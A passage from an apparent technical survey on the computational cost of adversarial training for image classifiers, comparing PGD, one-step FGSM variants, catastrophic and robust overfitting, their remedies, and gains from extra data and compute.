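Pan and Yao's PGD run took 6,954 seconds, or 1.9 hours, about a quarter less than the estimate. Using fewer than ten attack steps would explain the shorter time, and so would fixed overhead. Loading and cropping images takes the same time regardless of the number of attack steps. The FGSM time already includes this work, so scaling up that time counts the work too many times. For the same reason, standard training probably takes a little longer than 0.33 hours.

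The multiplier hardly matters at this scale because the whole run takes no more than an afternoon. Adversarial training also adds no computation at prediction time, unlike randomized smoothing.

A FLOP count is a poor guide to training time. Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ FLOPs with about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 GPUs, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU-hour. At that rate the ten-step run would take five minutes, but small networks on small images seldom run near a GPU's top speed. Training time also depends on the type of chip. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a non-adversarial training job took 24 hours on 128 GPUs and 2.1 hours on 256 of Google's TPU chips. The GPUs used nearly six times as many chip-hours.

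### What a stopwatch shows

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training with one to forty steps. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, a batch size of 30 and a single RTX 3090 GPU. The time per epoch closely followed a straight line:

$$T(K)\;\approx\;5.4+2.65\,K\ \text{seconds}$$

The 5.4 seconds are the cost of an ordinary epoch. Dividing the measured times by it gives multipliers to set beside the two counts:

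| Attack steps | Seconds per epoch | Measured multiplier | Weighted count | All passes alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 10 | 32.3 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 11 |
| 20 | 58.0 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 21 |
| 40 | 110.5 | 20.5 | 27.7 | 41 |

Training with ten attack steps took six times as long as ordinary training, rather than eight or eleven times. Each attack step added about half the time of an ordinary epoch, whereas the weighted count predicts two-thirds. This is probably because ordinary training does some work once per batch that the attack doesn't repeat. With batches of 30, the optimiser updates all of this network's roughly 6.5 million weights some 2,000 times per epoch. A larger batch would reduce the share of time spent on these updates and bring the measured multiplier closer to the weighted count.

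Because the time grows linearly with the number of steps, a developer can predict the time for a run with many steps from two runs with few. In Johnson and Rim's data, the times for one and two steps differ by 2.8 seconds, so each step takes 2.8 seconds and the rest of the work takes 5.0. The predicted time for ten steps is therefore 33.0 seconds, and the measured time was 32.3. For forty steps, the prediction is 117 seconds, which is 6% too high.

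### Memory

Adding attack steps multiplies training time but barely increases peak memory, so ten steps need about as much memory as one. During a forward pass, the program stores each layer's outputs because the backward pass needs them. After computing the gradient for an attack step, it can free that storage and keep only the current perturbation δ, which is no larger than the image.

Pan and Yao's measurements support this. FGSM training and PGD training with weight averaging had the same peak memory use, 1.39 GB on CIFAR-10 and 4.56 GB on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. The PGD runs took about 3.5 times as long as the FGSM runs on both datasets.

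Memory use stays flat only because the program treats δ as a constant when it updates the weights, a shortcut justified by Danskin's theorem. Differentiating back through the attack would require keeping the stored outputs of all ten steps until the end, which would take roughly eleven times the storage. TRADES needs more memory because its update handles clean and altered images together. Teymourian and colleagues put its memory use at about three times that of plain PGD for the same batch. Splitting each batch into smaller parts and adding up their gradients avoids the problem but slows training somewhat.

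### Why more machines help only so far

Two GPUs cannot split the ten steps between them, because each step starts from the change that the previous one produced. Johnson and Rim also point out that no reordering of the steps removes this dependence.

A developer can split the batch across GPUs. Each GPU attacks its own share of the images, and the GPUs exchange no data until the weight update, when they combine their gradients. Adversarial training therefore spreads across machines about as easily as ordinary training does. Communication takes up a smaller share of the training time, because the attack steps add computation but no gradient exchanges.

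The limit comes from the updates. If t is the time for one forward and backward pass on a GPU's share of the batch, then a run with U updates takes at least

$$U\times(K+1)\times t$$

Adding GPUs at a fixed batch size gives each GPU a smaller share of the batch, which lowers t until the GPUs are mostly idle. After that, adding more doesn't shorten the run. A larger batch reduces U, but very large batches need their own learning-rate schedule, and training doesn't work at every batch size.

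The best-documented ImageNet example of how large this extra computation can get is *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). Xie, Wu and colleagues trained on 128 V100 GPUs with 32 images on each, or 4,096 per batch. Their attack took 30 steps of one brightness level each. It needed many steps because each was small and the allowed change was large, at up to 16 levels, four times the usual ImageNet budget.

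Training for 110 epochs on 1.28 million images took about 34,000 updates. Each update came after 30 attack steps, so the run consisted of more than a million rounds that had to be done one after another. Training ResNet-101 took about 38 hours, or roughly 4 seconds per update and 0.13 seconds per round. ResNet-152, a deeper network, took about 52 hours.

### ImageNet and larger models

The two runs took about 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. Xie and colleagues estimate that a 30-step attack multiplies the total computation by about 30, while the factor is 21 by the weighted count. Ordinary training of the same ResNet-101 on the same schedule would therefore take roughly 160 to 230 GPU-hours, or less than two hours on their 128 GPUs.

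With this training, the network reached 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method. Both figures are for targeted attacks, in which the attacker must make the network predict a particular wrong class, chosen at random. This is harder than causing any error, so the figures are not comparable with the untargeted results on RobustBench.

According to *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022), most adversarial training methods had only been tried on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST because of the "huge computational expense." Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, often train for longer as well. The experiments in that paper ran for 300 epochs, almost three times as many as Xie's group used. The larger networks in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* needed 32 or 64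 TPU cores even though the default attack was a single FGSM step. One-step attacks are among several shortcuts that lower the multiplier but carry their own risks.

In the 2021 study of self-supervised training, 300 epochs of ordinary training for ViT-H, a very large vision transformer and the largest model tested, took about 625 TPU-days, or a little over a day on 512 TPUs. If a ten-step attack multiplied the time by 7.7, the run would take about 4,800 TPU-days, or more than nine days on the same chips. A three-step attack would triple the original time to about 1,900 TPU-days. These adversarial figures are rough projections, and self-supervised training differs from training a classifier, so they indicate only the scale.

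### Multipliers beyond the attack

The factor of 8 or 9 compares one adversarial update with one ordinary update on the same batch and the same network. The total cost of a robust model is a product:

$$\text{total}\;=\;\text{attack multiplier}\times\text{standard cost per image}\times\text{images processed}\times\text{training runs}$$

Adversarial training tends to raise the other three factors too, because robust classification benefits from larger networks and more data. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained took over 10²¹ FLOPs, at least 60,000 times the standard ResNet-18 run in the budget above. The attack and the TRADES loss account for a factor of 9. The model processed about 500 million images instead of 5 million, which is another factor of 100. The remaining factor of more than 60 comes from the larger network. A budget of ten times the compute of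 an ordinary model is therefore thousands of times too small to match the published record.

The number of runs is the easiest factor to overlook, because papers usually report the computation for only one. Before their main experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues searched for suitable batch sizes and learning rates, and found that the best values changed with dataset size. The experiments they based their predictions on then took 238 training runs and over 10²² FLOPs, an order of magnitude more than training their best model took.

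Tuning can also use up the computation saved by a weaker attack. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method no longer counts as fast if it takes several runs to find settings that work, since the developer could have used a multi-step attack from the start. By the weighted count, an FGSM run takes 5 forward passes per image and a ten-step PGD run takes 23, so five FGSM runs use more computation than one PGD run. This comparison is slightly unfair to FGSM, because PGD training also has settings to tune. But when Teymourian and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings for a one-step method on a set of medical images, the search used as much computation as two ten-step PGD runs.

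Testing adds less computation. Pan and Yao choose the final version of each model by its accuracy under a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images. Repeating that test after every epoch would add about 2% to the computation for ten-step PGD training, but 14% to that for standard training. Stronger tests need much more. Xie and colleagues attacked their finished models with up to 2,000 steps. Running that attack once on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes about as much computation as 200 million forward passes, almost half of what an ordinary 110-epoch training run needs.

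## Cheaper versions and how they fail

By the weighted count, a ten-step attack takes as much compute as 20 forward passes per image, while the weight update that follows takes as much as 3. Most attempts to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training therefore target the attack.

### Two gradients from one backward pass

The backward pass of a weight update normally stops at the first layer's weights. Extending it to the pixels adds very little computation and gives the input gradient as well. Free adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses that gradient for the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, set out the procedure for one batch:

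1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, keeping the gradients for both the weights and the input.
3. Move every entry of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the allowed range.
4. Update the weights.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the batch has had m rounds, then carry δ over to the next batch.

To make up for the repeats, the program makes m times fewer passes through the data. A run then takes about as much compute as ordinary training with the same number of weight updates. However, the network learns less from those updates because it sees the same images m times in a row. With m = 8, Wong and colleagues needed 80 epochs, counting every repeat, to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while seven-step PGD needed 10. Both runs took about 17 minutes, so the free version saved no time.

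### One step from a random start

Free adversarial training works even though a perturbation left over from other images should be a poor starting point for an attack. Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came from not starting at zero. They returned to FGSM training, which researchers had long dismissed as too weak, and started each attack from a uniformly random point in the allowed set. They then took one gradient-sign step of size α and clipped the result.

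They also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. One is a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run, and the other is arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with these techniques at ε = 8/255, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
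| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's δ | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
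| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Both settings that scored zero, a step of 8/255 from zero and a step of 16/255 from a random start with clipping, change each pixel value by exactly 8/255, up or down, unless its gradient is zero. With a step of 10/255 from a random start, about 62% of the changes reach the 8/255 limit and the rest are spread between 2/255 and 8/255. Wong and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on the extreme values learns to resist only those, so the training examples need to cover the whole allowed set. In their tests, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 and dropped to zero for steps above 11/255.

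A network trained against a weak attack might resist only weak attacks. To rule this out, one study trained two small MNIST networks and checked them with an exact solver. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved that no allowed change could flip the network's answer on 96.8% of test digits after one-step training and 96.7% after 40-step PGD training.

### Is robust training as cheap as standard training?

Wong and colleagues conclude that robust training need not take more computation than standard training in practice. On their hardware, their one-step method reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes. The original PGD code from Mądry's group took 4,966 minutes, nearly 800 times as long, to reach a similar accuracy. But seven-step PGD with the same DAWNBench techniques reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack accounts for a factor of only 2.8. The other factor of about 280 comes from the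 shorter schedule, the 16-bit arithmetic and a different network, and those changes speed up standard training too.

The claim is not literally true per epoch. Wong and colleagues themselves equate one epoch of one-step training with two standard epochs, while the weighted count gives 1.7.

One-step training also produces less robust models. In the table, seven-step PGD is 4.6 points ahead. Pan and Yao, who trained every method with the same network and schedule, found a wider gap under AutoAttack. One-step training from a random start averaged 43.1% accuracy, and PGD with weight averaging averaged 50.5%. The one-step figure had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, so a single run may do much worse than the average.

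On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared one-step training only with the free method. With perturbations of up to 4/255, one-step training reached 30.2% robust accuracy in 12 hours on four GPUs. Free training reached 31.1% in 52 hours, and its clean accuracy was five points higher. The claim is thus reasonable for moderate robustness to small changes, if "no more" means less than twice as much, but it does not hold for the best robustness a given network can reach.

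### Attacking through one layer, or all images at once

YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), another 2019 method, keeps the number of steps but greatly reduces the computation in most of them. By the chain rule, the input gradient is J₁ᵀp, where J₁ is the Jacobian of the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass, so YOPO holds p fixed for several steps and recomputes only the first layer's part. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first layer accounts for about 1.8 million of the network's 560 million multiplications, so such a step takes about 0.3% as much computation as a full one.

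The weakness is that p depends on which units are active in the later layers, so it goes out of date as δ grows and those units change. If the first layer is a plain convolution, J₁ is constant as well, so all the steps that reuse p between two full passes follow the same direction and amount to one larger step. The attack therefore still needs several full passes to follow a curved loss. With three passes, the weighted multiplier is about 3, compared with 7.7 for ten-step PGD.

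Universal adversarial training, also from Shafahi's group, shares one perturbation across all images and improves it a little with each batch. This is cheap because no image needs its own search. But the shared change can never do more damage than separate ones:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\sum_i L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\;\le\;\sum_i\max_{\delta_i\in\Delta}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

A single change shared by all images can raise the loss much less than separate attacks on each image. Suppose the input gradients of the loss at two images are (3, −1) and (−1, 2), as in the toy ReLU network earlier, and ε = 0.1. Separate attacks raise the two losses by 0.4 and 0.3. The best shared change is (0.1, 0.1), which raises them by 0.2 and 0.1. Training on it protects mainly against an attacker who must use the same change on every image.

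Shared perturbations are more useful as a starting point for the attack. FGSM-UAP, a method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, starts its one-step attack from a universal perturbation instead of random noise. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.4%, six points higher than with a random start, and training took about a third longer.

### Penalties in place of an attack

Training can also skip the search and penalise sensitivity directly. For the Jacobian, a program need not compute all ten rows. It can draw a random unit vector v with one entry per class, run one backward pass from v·f(x), and use the identity

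$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\,10\,\|\nabla_x\,(v\cdot f(x))\|_2^2\,\Big]\;=\;\|J\|_F^2$$

A curvature penalty compares the input gradients at two nearby points:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

Here h is a small distance and z is a direction, usually close to that of the gradient. The penalty is zero if the loss is linear between the two points.

To reduce either penalty, the program must differentiate a gradient with respect to the weights, which means backpropagating through a backward pass. For the Jacobian penalty, the forward pass and input gradient take 2 units of compute, and differentiating through both takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6, or twice as much as ordinary training. A curvature penalty needs two gradients, so it takes about four times as much compute as ordinary training. Both penalties still take much less compute than ten-step PGD.

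In the experiments described earlier, models trained with a curvature penalty or a gradient penalty were also several points less robust than adversarially trained models. A penalty measures the loss at or near the training image, while an attack searches out to the edge of the allowed set and measures the loss there.

### How one-step training collapses

The zeros in Wong and colleagues' table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training with a one-step attack. It happens within an epoch or so, unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual. Teymourian and colleagues traced how the loss around an image changes:

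1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear across the allowed set. One gradient step lands close to the worst point, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD is similar.
2. The training attack always moves about the same distance, so the network can reduce its loss by fitting the points at that distance. The decision boundary begins to wrap around the clean image and the altered one.
3. The loss now rises and falls again between those two points. A full-size step jumps over the peak and lands where the loss is low, sometimes lower than at the clean image.
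4. Training on such examples does nothing to flatten the peak, and it keeps growing. A multi-step attack climbs it and fools the network.

A small example shows how the one-step attack fails. Let s be the fraction of the budget used, and suppose the loss along the attack's direction is 0.1 + 8s(1 − s). The slope at the clean image is 8, so linear extrapolation predicts a loss of 8.1 after a full step, but the actual loss is 0.1, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%. An attack that takes steps of a quarter of the budget stops halfway, where the loss is 2.1 and that probability is 12%.

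Measurements are consistent with this explanation. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network trained at 8/255. It remained accurate against FGSM changes of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply for changes of only 2/255. Wong and colleagues found that successful PGD changes against a collapsed network tend to lie well inside the allowed set, while those against a robust network lie near the set's edge.

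In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) followed the collapse batch by batch. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a rerun with frequent checkpoints, the main drop took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they match, fell from 0.82 to zero.

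Pan also explains why training does not recover by itself. He kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but the network lost about 70% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Because the loss is nearly flat, gradient descent does little to move the weights back. This explanation is compatible with the bent loss surface, which describes the same event in terms of the input instead of the weights.

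Other accounts focus on what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a trigger pattern in the input. On that view, the FGSM change acts as the trigger.

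### A test for every epoch

A training program normally logs clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack, and both tend to rise during the collapse. To detect it, the developer needs to run a multi-step attack on held-out images after every epoch and watch for a sudden drop in accuracy.

By the weighted count, ten-step PGD on 1,000 images takes as much compute as 21,000 forward passes, or about 8% of a one-step training epoch on CIFAR-10. Using 200 images reduces this to under 2%, with a sampling error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 45% to near zero.

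The attack needs enough steps to detect the collapse. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, because three steps of 2/255 cover only 6/255 and the distorted gradients sent the attack in the wrong directions. Wong and colleagues used five steps on a single training batch, which worked for them, but ten steps are safer.

Even a ten-step attack can miss a failure. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear. The ELLE networks they selected with a ten-step attack averaged 50.7% accuracy under that attack but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. A spread that wide implies that at least one network had almost no robustness. The per-epoch test takes little compute and can catch some failures during training, but the finished model still has to be tested with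 AutoAttack.

Teymourian and colleagues offer an earlier warning called PertAlign. It is the cosine similarity between the input gradients at the start of the attack and at the altered image. The attack already computes the first gradient, and extending the weight update's backward pass to the pixels gives the second, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one run it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

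### Remedies and what they cost

Early stopping keeps the weights from before the collapse and shortens training. In Wong and colleagues' runs, however, it reached only 39% to 40% robust accuracy and 71% clean accuracy, probably because training ended while the learning rate was still high.

GradAlign, which Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion introduced in 2020, works on the bending itself. It adds a penalty that grows as the gradients at an image and at a randomly shifted copy point in different directions:

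$$1-\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

Each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, note that GradAlign prevents the collapse even at ε = 16/255, where a random start fails, but makes training three to four times slower than a random start. The weighted count gives a similar ratio. One-step training takes 5 units of compute, and differentiating through two input gradients adds about 12, which makes the total 3.4 times as large and removes most of the saving over PGD.

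Niu and colleagues simplified GradAlign, keeping only the noise. Their method adds random noise to each image and runs FGSM with the noisy image as the training image, which adds negligible computation. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was 48.2% at 8/255 and 29.4% at 16/255, although the latter fell to 21.2% under AutoAttack. With Cutout, Mixup or CutMix in place of noise, robust accuracy at 16/255 was 0.00%.

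Noise alone gives almost no protection against a worst-case attack, but Niu and colleagues found that it makes the loss more nearly linear, which keeps the one-step attack accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that a random start works because clipping makes the average change smaller. That cannot explain Niu's result, because noise on the image does not count towards ε, so the total change can exceed the budget. Clean accuracy was 80.5% at ε = 8/255, and training on these larger changes may explain some of the loss.

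SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts the step size to the shape of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start of the attack, p its signs and g′ the gradient at the altered image. The program keeps a running average v of p·g′/‖g‖₁ and sets the largest step for the next batch to

$$\alpha^*\;=\;\min\!\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

The program uses 2ε if v is 1 or more. When the loss is linear, g′ = g and v = 1, so the program takes the longest step. At v = 0.5 the limit is 0.04, or about 10/255, and at v = 0 it is about 5/255. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*, so the network cannot fit one fixed distance. Both gradients are already available, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

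On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run. The adjustment mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. There, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, an established method that starts from stronger noise and does not clip, reached 1.9% with its usual settings. The gap was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step size, ten-step PGD accuracy on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other images, so a developer should repeat the per-epoch test on each new dataset.

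Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever held-out robust accuracy falls too far below its best value. The benchmark's procedure already includes the average and the test, so a reset adds no computation. However, the remedy fails with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts along with the weights. Pan therefore combines it with two loss terms that keep the predictions on clean and altered images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with these terms collapsed without resets, but none collapsed when resets were added. With resets, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45% over four runs, and training took about half as much computation as multi-step PGD.

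Pan and Yao's benchmark puts the cost and robustness of older methods on one scale, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| NuAT (penalises differences between clean and altered predictions) | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| LIET (removes label information during training) | 50.0% | 2,605 |
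| FGSM from a universal perturbation | 49.4% | 2,552 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| Free | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| FGSM from zero | 37.3% | 1,996 |

Plain FGSM avoids a score of zero here because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint, which amounts to early stopping. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods match or beat PGD training, but the one-step methods all use weight averaging, and the conclusion holds only against PGD without it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best one-step method is 0.4 points behind PGD with averaging and takes about 40% as long, which is a good trade-off.

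### Newer savings, from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods keep the multi-step attack but use it less often. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only a quarter of each batch. They favour images with a small margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, because these lie near the decision boundary. The network also trains on the unaltered images from the whole batch. On CIFAR-10, this gave 40.3% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.0% for attacking every image and 30.2% for attacking a random quarter.

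Ye and colleagues describe nearly a twofold reduction in training time, but it fell by only 22%, from 255.6 minutes to 198.5. The weighted count predicts a saving of about 62%, so something other than the attack must have taken up much of the time. The robustness figures may also be too high. The ordinarily trained network kept 11.6% accuracy under attack, where other studies report about zero, which suggests that the attack was weak. The tables contain no AutoAttack results.

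Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, skip the attack for the first part of training. On a ResNet-50, a standard epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch with 20-step PGD took 123.85 seconds. Replacing the first 10, 20 or 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with standard ones therefore saves 8%, 17% or 25% of the training time. With 20 standard epochs, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.21%, compared with 36.23% without them, and clean accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.0%. Robustness changed little with up to 30 standard epochs, then fell by a point at 40 and by more than three at 50.

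This change is easy, but the baseline is weak compared with the 50% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, and there are no ImageNet tests. It also saves less when the attack already takes little compute. By the weighted count, 20 standard epochs would save only 8% of the compute in a one-step run.

Johnson and Rim remove both the search and the input gradient, using what they call a low-rank Householder expansion. In a ReLU network, the difference between a layer's values before and after the activation shows which units switched off. Their program passes this difference through the remaining layers without their activations, giving one output direction per layer. It then penalises the network if moving its scores along these directions would change the prediction. This needs extra forward computation but only the usual backward pass.

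An epoch on MNIST took 12.7 seconds, about as long as an epoch of PGD training with 2.8 steps. An epoch of 40-step training took 8.7 times as long. The trained network matched 40-step PGD training for L2 changes of up to 1.2% of the image's norm, and matched three-step training for changes of up to 2%. But an undefended network still classified 98.6% of the digits correctly at 2%, so there is little to defend against at those sizes. At 15%, the method's accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for 40-step training. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.15, the figures were 12.6% and 47.8%. The expansion describes the network only near the original image, so it doesn't capture the effect of larger changes. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and selected the best of 25 random initialisations, which adds to the computation required.

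Sparse fine-tuning saves memory but almost no time. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) starts from a pretrained transformer and runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients. It then trains only the top 5% of the weights it searched and freezes the rest. On ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but the time for 40 epochs fell only from 4.86 to 4.84 hours. The attack still needs full passes through the network, and the program still computes all the gradients before discarding most of them.

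AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.6% for ViT-B, slightly above the 41.2% from training all the weights. It was about two points lower for the smaller ViT-S and almost three points lower for Swin-B. The method can help a developer whose model barely exceeds a GPU's memory, but it does not shorten training.

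## Buying robustness with data, model size and compute

The best of the methods compared so far give a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 about 50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Higher robust accuracy has taken more training images, larger networks and much more compute. The extra images are needed first, because without enough of them extra compute can make a network less robust.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

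By 2018, adversarial training could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even under attack. But the wide network that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images. They suspected that 50,000 training images were too few, and proved that such a shortage can occur in a simple problem that can be analysed exactly.

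In their Gaussian model, an input has d values and belongs to one of two classes, whose means are θ and −θ. Suppose each entry of θ is +1 or −1, so each input value is a signal of size 1 plus noise with standard deviation σ. The learner doesn't know θ, but it can estimate it by flipping the sign of the training inputs from the second class and averaging all the inputs. It can then use this average as the weights of a linear classifier.

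Let d = 3,072 and σ = 4. With one training example, each weight is the true entry plus an error about four times as large. On a new input, the signals add up to an average score of 3,072, while the errors mostly cancel and leave a standard deviation of about 940, so the classifier is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

An attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and errors in the weights do not cancel in that sum. The sum is about 10,100, so an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by 5,050 and makes about 98% of the predictions wrong. Averaging ten examples reduces the sum to about 4,020, so the same attack lowers the score by 2,010 and only about 0.2% of the predictions are wrong.

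Schmidt and colleagues proved that no cleverer method avoids the problem. When σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number n needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\;n\;\le\;c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for budgets that are neither tiny nor close to the size of the signal. Here c and c′ are constants. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, however much compute it uses. To prove it, they consider the best estimate of θ that anyone could make from the n examples. An attacker who subtracts that estimate from inputs of the first class, and adds it to inputs of the second, removes everything the learner could know about the difference between them. With few examples the estimate is small, so the change fits within the budget.

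Robustness can require fewer examples on other kinds of data. In a second model, every value is exactly +1 or −1. A linear classifier still needs many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and can learn from a single example. On the nearly binary MNIST digits, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples that a robust network needed. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

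### Robust overfitting

A shortage of images also limits how long it pays to train. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising throughout. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

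| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Ordinary training seldom behaves like this, so developers are used to training for as long as they can. In adversarial training without extra data, they should instead keep the weights that do best under attack on held-out images. Using 1,000 such images, Rice and colleagues selected a ResNet-18 checkpoint with 53.1% accuracy under attack, close to the 53.3% of the best checkpoint.

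Early stopping also explains much of the apparent gain from newer losses. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack, slightly above the best published TRADES result. That TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, and training to the end lowered it by more than six points.

Wider networks had higher best robust accuracy but did not solve the problem. Weight penalties, Cutout and MixUp did not meaningfully improve on early stopping. By contrast, adding 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%.

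### Making more images

Suitable extra photographs are not always available, so researchers tried to get more out of the original 50,000. Earlier attempts with MixUp and similar methods had failed. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) explains that these augmentations slow robust overfitting but do not raise peak robust accuracy on their own. Weight averaging can raise it if the weights it combines are still robust. Robust accuracy kept rising throughout training when CutMix was combined with weight averaging. A later version of the work, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), reports a gain of 2.87 points over an earlier result of 57.20%, without external data.

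Sven Gowal's group then trained a generative model on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and used it to produce new images. According to *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), this raised robust accuracy to 66.10%, almost nine points above the previous best. Even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution helped somewhat.

Generated images probably help because the classifier can no longer memorise its training set and has to classify correctly near many more plausible images. They help even though a generator trained on 50,000 photographs has no other source of information about cats or trucks.

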